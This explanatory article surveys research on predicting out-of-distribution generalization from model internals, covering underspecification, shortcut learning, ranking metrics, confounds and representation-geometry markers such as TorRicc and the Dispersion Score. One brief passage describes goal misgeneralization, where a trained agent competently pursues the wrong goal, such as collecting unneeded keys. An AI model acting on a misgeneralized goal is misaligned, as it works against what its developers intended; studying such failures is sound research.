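# Can inspecting internals predict which of two models generalizes better off-distribution?

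## How can two models with the same score behave differently on new data?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalization is a machine-learning model's ability to perform well on data that differ systematically from its training data. Developers usually measure in-distribution (ID) performance instead. They set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and report its accuracy on the part they set aside, which comes from the same source as the training data. In use, the model receives data from other sources, such as another hospital, another camera, or another kind of sentence. Two models with the same test score can perform very differently on these data. The difference must lie in what each model has learned, so researchers have begun to ask whether measurements inside the models could predict which one will do better.

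Suppose two models are trained to detect cows in photographs. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and few of the other animals do, then grass predicts the label about as well as the animal's shape does. A model that relies on grass and a model that relies on shape will get the same test score, but only the shape model will recognize a cow on a beach. A cue like grass, which predicts the right answer in training but not in the new setting, is called a shortcut.

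The example comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), who found in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that a commercial recognition service identified a cow in an alpine pasture with near certainty but missed cows on a beach or returned only vague labels such as "mammal". On photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the American Southwest, their classifier misidentified 19% of images from familiar camera sites and 41% from new ones. Cropping each photograph to the animal lowered the errors to 8% and 20%, but the error rate was still more than twice as high at new sites, so the scenery around the animal cannot have been the only cause.

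### Layers, activations and probes

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. Each layer receives a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the results, called its activations. Each photograph produces one vector of activations at each layer, so a set of photographs produces a cloud of vectors, which is the layer's representation of the set. Training adjusts the weights until the last layer, which can draw only flat boundaries through the cloud it receives, separates the classes. The grass model and the shape model both separate the classes on ID photographs, but their clouds may have quite different shapes.

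A common instrument for reading a representation is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared to a thermometer. They freeze the model, take the activations $h_k$ at layer $k$, and train a separate linear classifier on them:

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

Here $W$ and $b$ are the probe's parameters, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training the probe does not change the model. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error in naming the object fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. A probe can also use labels the model never trained on. For example, a probe for "grass or no grass" would show whether the cow classifier's activations carry that information, though not whether the classifier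 relies on it.

### Underspecification

Write $P$ for the distribution that produces the training and test data, and $\ell$ for a penalty on wrong answers. The test score estimates the risk of a model $f$ on $P$:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Suppose $f$ and $g$ give the same answer on every input that $P$ can produce. Then $R_P(f) = R_P(g)$, even if the models differ on other inputs. If a new distribution $Q$ puts weight on those other inputs, $R_Q(f)$ and $R_Q(g)$ can differ greatly, and no amount of test data from $P$ can reveal the difference.

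In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with nearly equal risk on $P$. Which model it returns then depends on arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the examples. They illustrate this with the standard model of an epidemic, where the unknowns are the transmission rate $\beta$ and the time $D$ for which a patient stays infectious. Early infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day infection fits the early data as well as 0.7 with a two-day infection, since both give growth of 0.2 per day. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and under 5% in the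 second.

In a more familiar kind of failure, a model needs the shortcut to get the best possible test score. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge suspicious, sometimes for reasons the photograph does not show, so every model that maximizes its score on such photographs will use the ink. Two models from the same procedure would then fail in the same way, and neither would be the better choice. Internal measurements are useful for ranking models only under underspecification, where a model with the intended rule and a model with a shortcut both score well.

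Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) quantify underspecification in *Predicting is not Understanding*. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models that a given architecture can express, and $\mathcal{H}'$ the largest subset whose members all fit the training and validation data well but almost always disagree with one another on OOD inputs. The degree of underspecification is the ratio $\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H}')/\mathrm{vol}(\mathcal{H})$. This definition is more an ideal than a practical procedure. For example, with two possible labels, three models cannot all disagree with one another on the same input. In practice, they train several models together, with a penalty that pushes each to respond to different features of the input, and use the number that still fit the data as an indication of underspecification. They conclude that ID accuracy cannot be used to select a model for OOD use without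 additional assumptions.

### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) took one copy of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and fine-tuned it 100 separate times on the same data. Only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the small classifier on top differed between runs. The task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. On held-out examples from MNLI, the dataset used for training, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

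McCoy and two co-authors had earlier built a second test, HANS, around three rules of thumb that a model could pick up from MNLI. One is lexical overlap, the assumption that a sentence entails any other sentence made of the same words. It works often enough in MNLI but fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". On the HANS sentences that defeat lexical overlap, accuracy across the 100 models ranged from 5% to 55%. On sentences that simply swap subject and object, as in this example, it ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%.

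Guessing would have scored 50%, so most of the models were consistently following the wrong rule, and even the best still followed it some of the time. On the other five main categories of HANS the models behaved much more alike, and in two of those nearly all of them failed. The random seed may therefore affect one aspect of OOD behaviour and not another. The split between models seems to be present in their weights as well as their outputs. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) summarizes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues, in which sorting the 100 models by their accuracy on the lexical-overlap sentences gave essentially the same two groups as sorting them by which basin of the loss landscape (training error as a function of the weights) they had settled in.

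### How general is the effect?

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same pattern in systems close to practical use. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in random seed. The standard deviation of accuracy across copies was 0.1 percentage points on the standard ImageNet test and 2.4 on heavily pixelated versions of the same images. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease from retinal photographs agreed closely on images from familiar cameras and less closely on images from a type of camera absent from training. Fifteen versions of a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records gave more varied results when the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed some of the laboratory tests. The evidence is weaker for skin conditions. Accuracy varied more between copies within single skin types than overall, but sampling noise could explain most of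 that difference.

They also repeated the HANS experiment with a larger BERT, this time varying the pretraining seed as well. Across 100 models, the rank correlation between MNLI accuracy and HANS accuracy was 0.07, where 1 means the two scores rank the models in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Among models of very different quality, OOD accuracy often rises with test accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. This pattern can't predict which of two models with equal test accuracy will do better OOD.

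The effect persists in recent systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) adapted a two-billion-parameter speech-recognition model six times on 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, starting from the same weights each time. The six runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobook speech, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers. The run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

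Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) provide the main counterevidence in *WILDS*, a benchmark of ten datasets with natural shifts, such as new hospitals, wildlife cameras and countries. They trained each model at least three times. The standard deviation across runs averaged 2.6 points OOD and 2.0 ID, excluding two datasets scored on small subgroups, where results vary more anyway. They suggest that the gap may be small because their training data is varied and because they chose models using a separate set of OOD examples.

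In five of the eight datasets behind that average, the ID figure comes from separately trained models that had seen data from the test source, so the ID and OOD figures describe different models. On one dataset, which concerns tumours in tissue slides, scores already varied by 5.2 points ID, so the models did not have equal scores there. On a molecular dataset and a code-completion dataset, the runs varied less OOD than ID, so a spread as wide as BERT's should not be expected everywhere. The speech experiments also give some support to the explanation based on variety. When Ginjala and colleagues went from 460 hours of speech to a larger and more varied 960, the seed had less influence on error gaps between groups of speakers, though it still had some. Going from 100 to 460 hours of uniformly clean speech had increased that influence.

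Larger models may also diverge less between seeds, but the evidence is indirect. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word-by-word predictions of language models trained with different seeds. Predictions became more similar again late in training for larger models, but never did for smaller ones. They agreed least on rare words, which have the least training data. Agreement averaged over ordinary text also does not guarantee agreement on unusual inputs. In the speech experiments, a version with four times the parameters still showed a spread of 2.66 points OOD, compared with 0.06 ID, over three seeds.

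### Four kinds of shift

"New data" covers several different situations, and a measurement that forecasts performance in one of them need not forecast it in another.

In the mildest kind of shift, the classes and scenes stay the same, but the photographs are corrupted by blur, pixelation or snow. A cow classifier that fails on these images does so because the corruption makes its cue hard to detect, whichever cue it relies on.

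In a shift to new classes, the test data contains categories that were absent from training. The cow classifier has no output for "goat" or "sheep", so researchers freeze it, train a linear probe on its activations with labels for the new animals, and score the probe instead of the model's own decisions. The score measures whether the representation has kept distinctions that the original task did not require. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) do this with networks trained on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image collection and tested on other collections such as CIFAR-100. They also find that networks with nearly identical ID accuracy can differ markedly on this test.

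A shortcut stops working when the link between cue and label breaks, though the labels keep their meaning and the images may be clear. The cow on the beach and HANS are both examples. A representation rich enough to pass the new-classes test may hold both grass and shape, so passing tells us little about which of them the final decision uses.

The last kind concerns systems that act. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) distinguishes an agent that becomes incompetent in a new setting from one that competently pursues the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. In its example, an agent was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Training had more boxes than keys, so collecting every key worked well. When tested with more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for. A better-known case comes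 from the video game CoinRun. The paper also points out that the usual remedies can make this problem worse. If an agent plans with a model of the world and a mistaken estimate of reward, improving its model of the world makes it better at achieving the wrong goal.

### Why not simply test more?

One way to address underspecification is a stress test, a set of inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. HANS is an effective one, but McCoy and his co-authors could write it only because they had already guessed which rules of thumb a model might adopt.

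A toy problem in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows how a guess about what a network has learned can be wrong. The network learns to tell stars from moons in images where stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons are smaller and appear in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these data: shape, location, and a count of white pixels. A test that varies the size of the objects rules out pixel-counting but not location, which is the rule a standard network learned.

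Passing one stress test is also poor evidence that a model will pass another. Among the 100 larger BERT models of D'Amour and colleagues, rank correlations between HANS and the other language stress tests lay between about −0.1 and 0.2. They also showed mathematically that, for each trained copy of a simple network, a small shift of the inputs roughly triples that copy's error while barely affecting another copy with the same test score. The direction of the harmful shift depends on the copy's random weights, so in such a case no list of tests fixed before training would reveal every model's weakness. Even when the shift is easy to name, data may be scarce. D'Amour and colleagues had 287 images from the unfamiliar retinal camera, compared with 3,712 in the standard test set.

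A measurement that needs only the model and familiar data would avoid the guess. Chou and colleagues call such a measurement a marker. It is a function that takes a network's weights and a set of in-distribution examples and returns a single number, meant to indicate how the network will fail on data nobody has collected yet.

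## What would count as predicting the better model?

A marker $m$ assigns a value $m(f, D)$ to a model $f$ and a set $D$ of ID examples. To forecast with this value, researchers first fix a direction, for example that higher values go with better OOD accuracy. They then predict that $f$ will be more accurate than $g$ on the new distribution $Q$ whenever $m(f, D) > m(g, D)$. A random guess would be right half the time, so one correct prediction is weak evidence. Researchers therefore compute the marker for many models, measure each model's OOD accuracy, and compare the two rankings.

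### Scoring a ranking

Suppose five models have these scores:

| Model | ID accuracy | Marker | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.91 | 68% |
| B | 95% | 0.84 | 75% |
| C | 95% | 0.77 | 72% |
| D | 90% | 0.60 | 61% |
| E | 84% | 0.52 | 55% |

They form ten pairs. The marker picks the wrong model in two of them (A over B, and A over C) and the right one in the other eight, so its pairwise accuracy is 80%. Kendall's rank correlation, written $\tau$, is the number of right pairs minus the number of wrong pairs, divided by the total:

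$$\tau = \frac{8 - 2}{10} = 0.6$$

If there are no ties and the marker ranks a share $p$ of the pairs correctly, it ranks $1 - p$ incorrectly, so $\tau = p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$. Pairwise accuracy is therefore $(\tau + 1)/2$, which here gives 0.8 again. For example, *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (Ng, Cho and colleagues, 2022) scores image classifiers by how often their predictions stay the same when an unlabelled OOD image changes slightly. The score's average $\tau$ of 0.75 corresponds to picking the better model in about seven pairs out of eight.

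Most papers in this area report Spearman's rank correlation instead, which compares each model's position in the two rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two positions and $n$ is the number of models, then without ties

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Model A ranks first by the marker and third by OOD accuracy, B and C each differ by one place, and D and E have the same rank on both. The squared differences add up to 6, so $\rho = 1 - 36/120 = 0.7$. Spearman's $\rho$ can't be converted exactly into the share of pairs ordered correctly.

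Both correlations describe the whole ranking, but a developer choosing one model to deploy cares mostly about the top. In the example, the model that the marker ranks first is only the third best. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) therefore also reports a weighted version of $\tau$, which is better suited to selecting the best model. Two scores with nearly the same correlation can select models with very different accuracy. In *TopoGeoScore*, Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026) removed one term from the procedure that fits their score for saved copies of an image classifier. The score's Spearman correlation with OOD accuracy barely changed, from −0.641 to −0.645 (lower scores should mean better models), but the accuracy of the selected copy fell from 92.5% to 70.5%.

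### The baseline to beat

ID accuracy alone gets seven of the ten pairs in the example right. It can't decide the other three, because A, B and C have the same ID score. The marker has a pairwise accuracy of 80%, but it gets the same seven pairs right and only one of the other three, which is worse than random guessing would do on average.

Real populations often look like this because OOD accuracy tends to rise in step with ID accuracy. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) plotted OOD accuracy against ID accuracy in experiments with more than 3,000 trained models. They rescaled both axes with the probit function (the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function), which spreads out accuracies near 0% and 100%. Among 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set that closely follows the original collection process, a straight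 line explained 99.5% of the variance. For models tested on satellite photographs from later years and scored on the worst region, it explained 98.4%. Changing the hyperparameters (settings such as model size and regularization strength), the amount of training data, or the number of training epochs (passes through the data) moved models along the line but not off it. Where the fit is this close, ID accuracy already ranks models of different quality almost perfectly, so a marker that produces the same ranking adds nothing.

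The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy does not hold for some shifts. On tissue slides from a new hospital, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. A marker would be most useful in a case like this. The relationship can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used handwritten digits whose colour correlated with their label, and added wrong labels to the training data. With few wrong labels, ID and OOD accuracy rose together, but with many, models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy.

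Researchers can control for ID accuracy by comparing only models with matching ID scores, as with the 100 copies of BERT. If the scores differ, they can compute a partial correlation. They fit a curve that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy and keep each model's residual, which is its distance above or below the curve. They fit a second curve that predicts the marker from ID accuracy, then correlate the two sets of residuals.

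In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested whether success on one OOD test set goes with success on another. They fine-tuned language models of up to 32 billion parameters on natural language inference and tracked their accuracy on seven other inference datasets. In the residuals left after removing ID accuracy, the same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another. A marker that predicts accuracy on one OOD test set may therefore fail on another, even when the task is the same.

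An internal marker should also beat scores that need only the model's outputs. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, compare how much a model's output changes between two related images (two photographs of the same class, or two X-rays of the same patient) with how much it changes between unrelated ones:

$$\mathrm{STAMP} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared change, related pairs}}{\text{mean squared change, unrelated pairs}}$$

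The score uses only ID images. Across 27 ImageNet classifiers, its Spearman correlation with OOD accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.98 on five test sets, and between 0.66 and 0.95 after controlling for ID accuracy. The results were weaker for 44 chest X-ray models, where STAMP's correlations were 0.84 to 0.86 on three outside datasets, compared with 0.86 to 0.89 for the models' plain ID scores. STAMP did add some information beyond ID score and model size, with a partial correlation of 0.54 after controlling for both. There is little reason to inspect the models' internals if an internal marker does no better than this on the same models.

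### What data does the forecast need?

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by the OOD data they require. With enough labelled OOD examples, a developer can measure both models' accuracy directly. With only unlabelled OOD inputs, the developer can still check how each model responds to them, for example how confident it is. A marker requires no OOD data.

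OOD labels can also enter a forecast indirectly. If researchers compute a marker at every layer and report the layer that correlates best with OOD accuracy, they have used OOD labels to choose the layer. Some methods are hard to classify. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) describe their score as needing no data or labels from the target domain. The score uses circuits, the small parts of a network's computation that produce its predictions for each class. But it compares each class's circuit on the training domain with its circuits on a sample of other domains, and extracting those circuits appears to require inputs from the other domains. Even if the target is not among them, the score isn't an ID-only marker.

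Predictors that use unlabelled OOD inputs are effective on some datasets but not others. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of them on 29 OOD datasets, with 1,444 trained models. It counted a predictor as effective on a dataset if its Spearman correlation with true accuracy was above 0.7. Nine of the ten were effective on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but none were effective on either of two collections of wildlife-camera photographs.

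The predictors did worst on three datasets where a shortcut stops working, with at most one of the ten effective on each. In CelebA's training photographs of celebrities, most people with blond hair are women. Models trained on them tend to confidently label blond men as not blond, so a predictor that relies on confidence will overestimate the models' accuracy. One predictor, COTT, had a correlation of 0.99 on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images but −0.88 on Waterbirds, where the background is the shortcut and COTT systematically ranked worse models above better ones.

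One of the ten, the Dispersion Score, uses internal features. It measures how far apart the clusters of activations for the predicted classes are. It was the best of the ten on CelebA, with a correlation of 0.60, and the only effective one on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, at 0.78. These results give some support for inspecting internals. But on CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments, its correlation was −0.85, so it isn't reliable either.

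These correlations don't control for ID accuracy, so some of the predictors may succeed because they track it. On ImageNet-V2, for example, two predictors had correlations above 0.99, but Miller and colleagues had found that a linear fit on ID accuracy explained 99.6% of the variance there.

### Which models does it compare?

The choice of models to compare matters as much as the choice of data. Some studies compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at intervals during a single training run. A marker that ranks checkpoints can help a developer decide when to stop training. Other studies compare models from separate runs that differ in random seed or hyperparameters, which is closer to choosing between finished candidates. A customer choosing between models from different makers faces a harder comparison, because their architecture, training data and size may all differ.

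A method that predicts the better model in one set of models may not do so in another. Yu and colleagues note that earlier papers often compared only models with the same architecture, and mostly reported correlations above 0.95. Their benchmark, *ODP-Bench*, mixes architectures where possible, which they consider harder and more realistic.

### Confounds

A marker can correlate with OOD accuracy because both depend on something else. Among checkpoints, the obvious candidate is training progress. Accuracy usually rises during training while the activations change in many ways, so almost any quantity that changes steadily, including the epoch number, will rank the checkpoints well.

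Hyperparameters can have the same effect across runs. Suppose stronger regularization both shrinks a network's activations and improves its OOD accuracy. The size of the activations will then rank the models correctly, but the developer could have ranked them just as well from the regularization setting. Ng and colleagues warn that varying only a few hyperparameters can create this kind of correlation. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) proposes computing $\tau$ within small groups of models that differ in a single hyperparameter, then averaging over the groups. A marker that only tracks one setting will do well in the groups where that setting varies and poorly in the rest. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020), which sets out the rules of a contest in predicting generalization, uses a similar metric. Both works are about the gap between training and ordinary test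 performance, but the same problem arises OOD.

Model size is another confound, since larger models tend to do better both ID and OOD, and their internals differ from those of smaller models for many reasons. Boglioni and colleagues control for size by following one model through its training. But training progress then becomes a confound again, and regressing out ID accuracy only partly controls for it.

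Trying many markers also produces false successes, particularly in small populations. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, so a useless marker has a 1 in 60 chance of matching the OOD ranking perfectly, either as it stands or reversed. With twenty independent useless markers, the chance of at least one perfect match is about 29%. Two of the populations in *TopoGeoScore* contain five models each, and Hazratian and colleagues present them only as supporting evidence.

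That calculation counts reversed rankings because researchers often choose the sign after seeing the results. If they judged COTT by the size of its correlation alone, it would look excellent on both corrupted CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds. A developer choosing a model for Waterbirds without OOD labels would not know to reverse the ranking and would pick one of the worst.

### A worked case: TorRicc

These problems come together in TorRicc, a method that Hazratian and Zia (2026), in *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, propose for choosing between checkpoints with ID data alone. For each class, they take the activations of a sample of images, scale each vector to length one, and link two images if each is among the other's $k$ nearest neighbours. Closer images get stronger links. If $W$ is the matrix of link strengths and $\Delta$ is the diagonal matrix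 of its row sums, the normalized Laplacian of this graph is

$$L = I - \Delta^{-1/2} W \Delta^{-1/2}$$

The main marker, torsion, is the sum of the logarithms of $L$'s nonzero eigenvalues, averaged over the classes. A classical theorem relates it to the number of ways to connect all the images of a class without forming a loop, so graphs with many redundant paths tend to have higher torsion. Hazratian and Zia expect robust models to have simpler, less tangled classes and therefore lower torsion. A second marker, curvature, measures how much the neighbourhoods of linked images overlap, and should be higher in robust models. Their GeoScore standardizes both markers across the checkpoints of a run and subtracts curvature from torsion.

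For checkpoints of a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the graph-based marker torsion had a Spearman correlation of −0.88 with OOD accuracy, a strong correlation with the expected sign. But two much simpler statistics did slightly better. The feature norm, the typical length of the activation vectors, reached −0.91. Anisotropy, which measures how unevenly the activations spread over different directions, reached +0.93. The graph construction therefore gave no advantage in ranking these checkpoints.

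Hazratian and Zia also shuffled the labels, shuffled the features and rewired the graphs, and each time the correlations collapsed or reversed. This is good evidence that torsion depends on how the classes are arranged. Training progress could still explain the correlations, because that arrangement also develops during training.

Torsion selected the checkpoint from epoch 199, which was also the best available, with 89.75% OOD accuracy. *TopoGeoScore*, the follow-up paper, describes a ResNet-18 run on CIFAR-10 with the same best accuracy and 21 checkpoints, one every ten epochs. That run would have lasted about 200 epochs, so epoch 199 appears to be the last checkpoint. If so, a developer who took the last checkpoint would have done as well as torsion and better than GeoScore, which selected epoch 160 (86.25%), or curvature alone, which selected epoch 60 (71.25%). The original paper compares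 its selections with random and early checkpoints, which are easier to beat than the last one.

Both papers also leave ID accuracy out of their main comparisons. Miller and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 networks stay on the line relating ID and OOD accuracy throughout training when tested on CIFAR-10.2, a close relative of the test set used here. ID accuracy would probably have ranked these checkpoints at least as well as torsion did. The very small p-values in the original paper add little evidence, since neighbouring checkpoints share most of their training and are not independent observations.

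A second test, on corrupted images from a different collection called Tiny ImageNet, does not settle the objection about training progress. Torsion selected the checkpoint from epoch 20, with 32.5% accuracy, close to the 33.0% of the best checkpoint, from epoch 40. However, Hazratian and Zia write that they used the same checkpoints in both tests and computed every marker from CIFAR-10 data. An ID-only marker cannot depend on the test set, so torsion should have selected the same checkpoint both times, as curvature did. Its choice moved from epoch 199 to epoch 20, and GeoScore's moved from 160 to 60. Something other than the test set must have differed between the two experiments, and until it is clear what, the second result is hard to treat as evidence for the method.

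Hazratian and Zia offer GeoScore only for ranking checkpoints within a run, not for predicting the accuracy of unrelated models. To test whether torsion can also compare separately trained networks, one could train 21 that differ only in their random seed and check whether torsion ranks their final checkpoints by OOD accuracy. The networks would all be at the same point in training and have nearly equal ID scores.

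## Does the shape of class clusters forecast accuracy on new data?

TorRicc is a recent version of the older idea that a network should generalize well if its activations for each class form a tight cluster, far from those of other classes. Researchers tested this idea first on ordinary test data, then on corrupted images and on new classes. Separation between clusters has predicted generalization more reliably than tightness within them, and for new classes tightness appears to predict worse accuracy.

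### A competition to predict test accuracy

In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition called Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning. Entrants wrote programs that ranked trained networks by generalization gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The programs could use each network's weights and training data but no test data. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) points out that all the networks had almost zero training loss, so ranking them by gap was essentially the same as ranking them by test accuracy.

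Natekar and Sharma (2020), in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the winning entry. It relies partly on the Davies-Bouldin index, a standard measure of how cleanly a set of points divides into clusters. Let $S_i$ be the typical distance between the activations of class $i$ and their mean, and $M_{ij}$ the distance between the means of classes $i$ and $j$. With $\kappa$ classes, the index is

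$$\mathrm{DB} = \frac{1}{\kappa}\sum_{i=1}^{\kappa}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{S_i+S_j}{M_{ij}}$$

A low value means the clusters are narrow compared with the distances between them. For two classes with a scatter of 1 each and means 4 apart, the index is 0.5. If the means are 2 apart, it rises to 1. Doubling every activation leaves the ratio unchanged, so the index is comparable across networks whose activations differ in scale.

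The organizers scored entries by conditional mutual information, which *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* defines. Within each group of networks that share certain hyperparameters, they calculate how much it helps, in guessing which of two networks has the larger gap, to know which has the higher index. The score runs from 0 to 1, and entrants multiply it by 100. If a measure orders the same share $p$ of pairs correctly in every group, its score is

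$$100\,\bigl[1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\bigr]$$

Scores of 2, 25 and 44 then correspond to pairwise accuracies of about 58%, 79% and 87%. The score ignores direction, so a measure that orders only 21% of pairs correctly also gets 25.

Natekar and Sharma computed the index on the two practice sets, which contained 150 image classifiers. At the first layer it did poorly, scoring 1.8 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 for networks trained on photographs of house numbers. At the third layer from the end it scored 25 and 22, but they knew the data and architectures when they chose that layer.

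The winning entry multiplied the index by the network's error rate on blends of two training images from the same class. The product scored 44, 13, 9 and 26 on the four final tasks, which means it ranked very roughly 68% to 87% of pairs correctly, but it scored zero on the CIFAR-10 practice set. Cluster separation therefore helped win the competition but was not reliable by itself. Every test set also came from the same source as the training data.

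### When clusters shrink to points

If training continues after a classifier has stopped making training errors, its class clusters often keep tightening. Papyan, Han and Donoho described this in 2020 and called it neural collapse. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier summarize its four parts in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025). The activations of each class shrink toward their mean. The class means move to equal distances from their common centre, with the same angle between every pair. The final layer's weight vectors line up with these means. The classifier ends up assigning each input to the class with the nearest mean.

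The usual measure of the first part, called NC1, compares variation within classes to variation between them:

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\bigl(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of activations around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class means, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The measure is zero when collapse is complete.

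A collapsed network has an excellent Davies-Bouldin index on its training data but does not necessarily generalize better. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note that collapse often occurs on the training set but not the test set, and that longer training can make the last layer's activations less useful for other tasks. They also cite Harun and colleagues, who controlled the degree of collapse during training and found that stronger collapse made OOD inputs easier to detect but worsened OOD generalization.

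These two results are compatible. A network can more easily detect that a goat belongs to none of its training classes if those classes occupy tiny regions and everything else falls outside them. But telling goats from sheep requires some of the variation that collapse removes. This harm may depend on the training set, since Galanti and colleagues found that collapse can carry over to new classes when a network has trained on enough classes with many examples of each.

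### Separation between clusters, measured on the new data

Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, tested separation and tightness individually. They proposed the Dispersion Score, the one internal measure among the ten predictors in *ODP-Bench*. To compute it, they run unlabelled OOD images through a network and group the activations by the class that the network predicts. If group $j$ contains $m_j$ images with mean $\mu_j$, the mean of all the activations is $\bar\mu$, and there are $k$ groups, the score is

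$$\log \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j \lVert \bar\mu - \mu_j\rVert^2}{k-1}$$

The separation score rises as the groups move apart. The compactness score rises as each group's images move closer to its mean.

Xie and colleagues trained three architectures on each of three image collections and tested them on corrupted versions of the same collections, such as CIFAR-10 with 19 types of corruption at five levels of severity. A linear fit to the Dispersion Score explained between 96% and 97% of the variance in OOD error, averaged over architectures. Compactness was almost unrelated to error, perhaps because an image that lands in the middle of the wrong cluster still makes that cluster look compact.

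They also show that the distance between OOD activations and training activations is a poor guide to accuracy. From one corrupted test set to another, one measure of this distance rose only from 223.4 to 224.0, while accuracy fell from 61% to 47%.

These results are strong, but they do not show which of two models is better. Each correlation was measured on a single network across many test sets, so it shows that the score can predict which corruption will hurt that network most. Comparing networks is harder because the score depends on the size of the activations. If a second network had the same clusters at twice the scale, its score would be higher by $\log 4$, although its predictions could be identical. The mixed results in *ODP-Bench*, which did compare networks, are a reason for caution. The score also requires images from the new setting, whereas the Davies-Bouldin index and NC1 require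 only familiar data.

### The dimension of a class

Chou and colleagues tried to forecast performance on new classes using only familiar data. They took the activations of the penultimate layer, just before the final classifier, and treated each class as a solid shape made up of its points and everything between them. They call this an object manifold.

To measure how easily a flat boundary can separate the manifolds, they consider random projections into fewer dimensions, much as a lamp casts the shadow of a solid object on a wall. With many dimensions the shadows of two classes stay apart, and with too few they overlap. The critical dimension $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary still separates the classes at least half the time. For $P$ classes,

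$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\, D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,\bigl(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2}\bigr)}$$

The three quantities on the right describe the parts of each manifold that matter most for drawing the boundary. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ counts the directions in which those parts vary. The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the size of this variation relative to the manifold's centre. The effective utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$ lies between 0 and 1. It falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate, and it approaches 0 if the manifolds shrink to points.

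A low effective dimension makes the training classes easier to separate, since it lowers $N_{\text{crit}}$, but Chou and colleagues found that it is a sign of lower accuracy on new classes. For example, the PyTorch library offers two sets of weights for the image classifier RegNet X (1.6GF). The first has an effective dimension of 11.35 and a utility of 0.935, and the second has 9.19 and 0.908. If the effective radius were 1 for both, separating two classes would take about 12 dimensions with the first set and 10 with the second. The second set is also more accurate on ImageNet, at 79.7% against 77.0%. But when Chou and colleagues used each network's activations to tell 196 kinds of car apart, the first set reached 54.0% and the second 40.5%.

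They suggest that a network with low dimension and utility relies on a small set of features that are useful mainly for its training classes. They also link this to shortcut learning, but their experiments do not test that link.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

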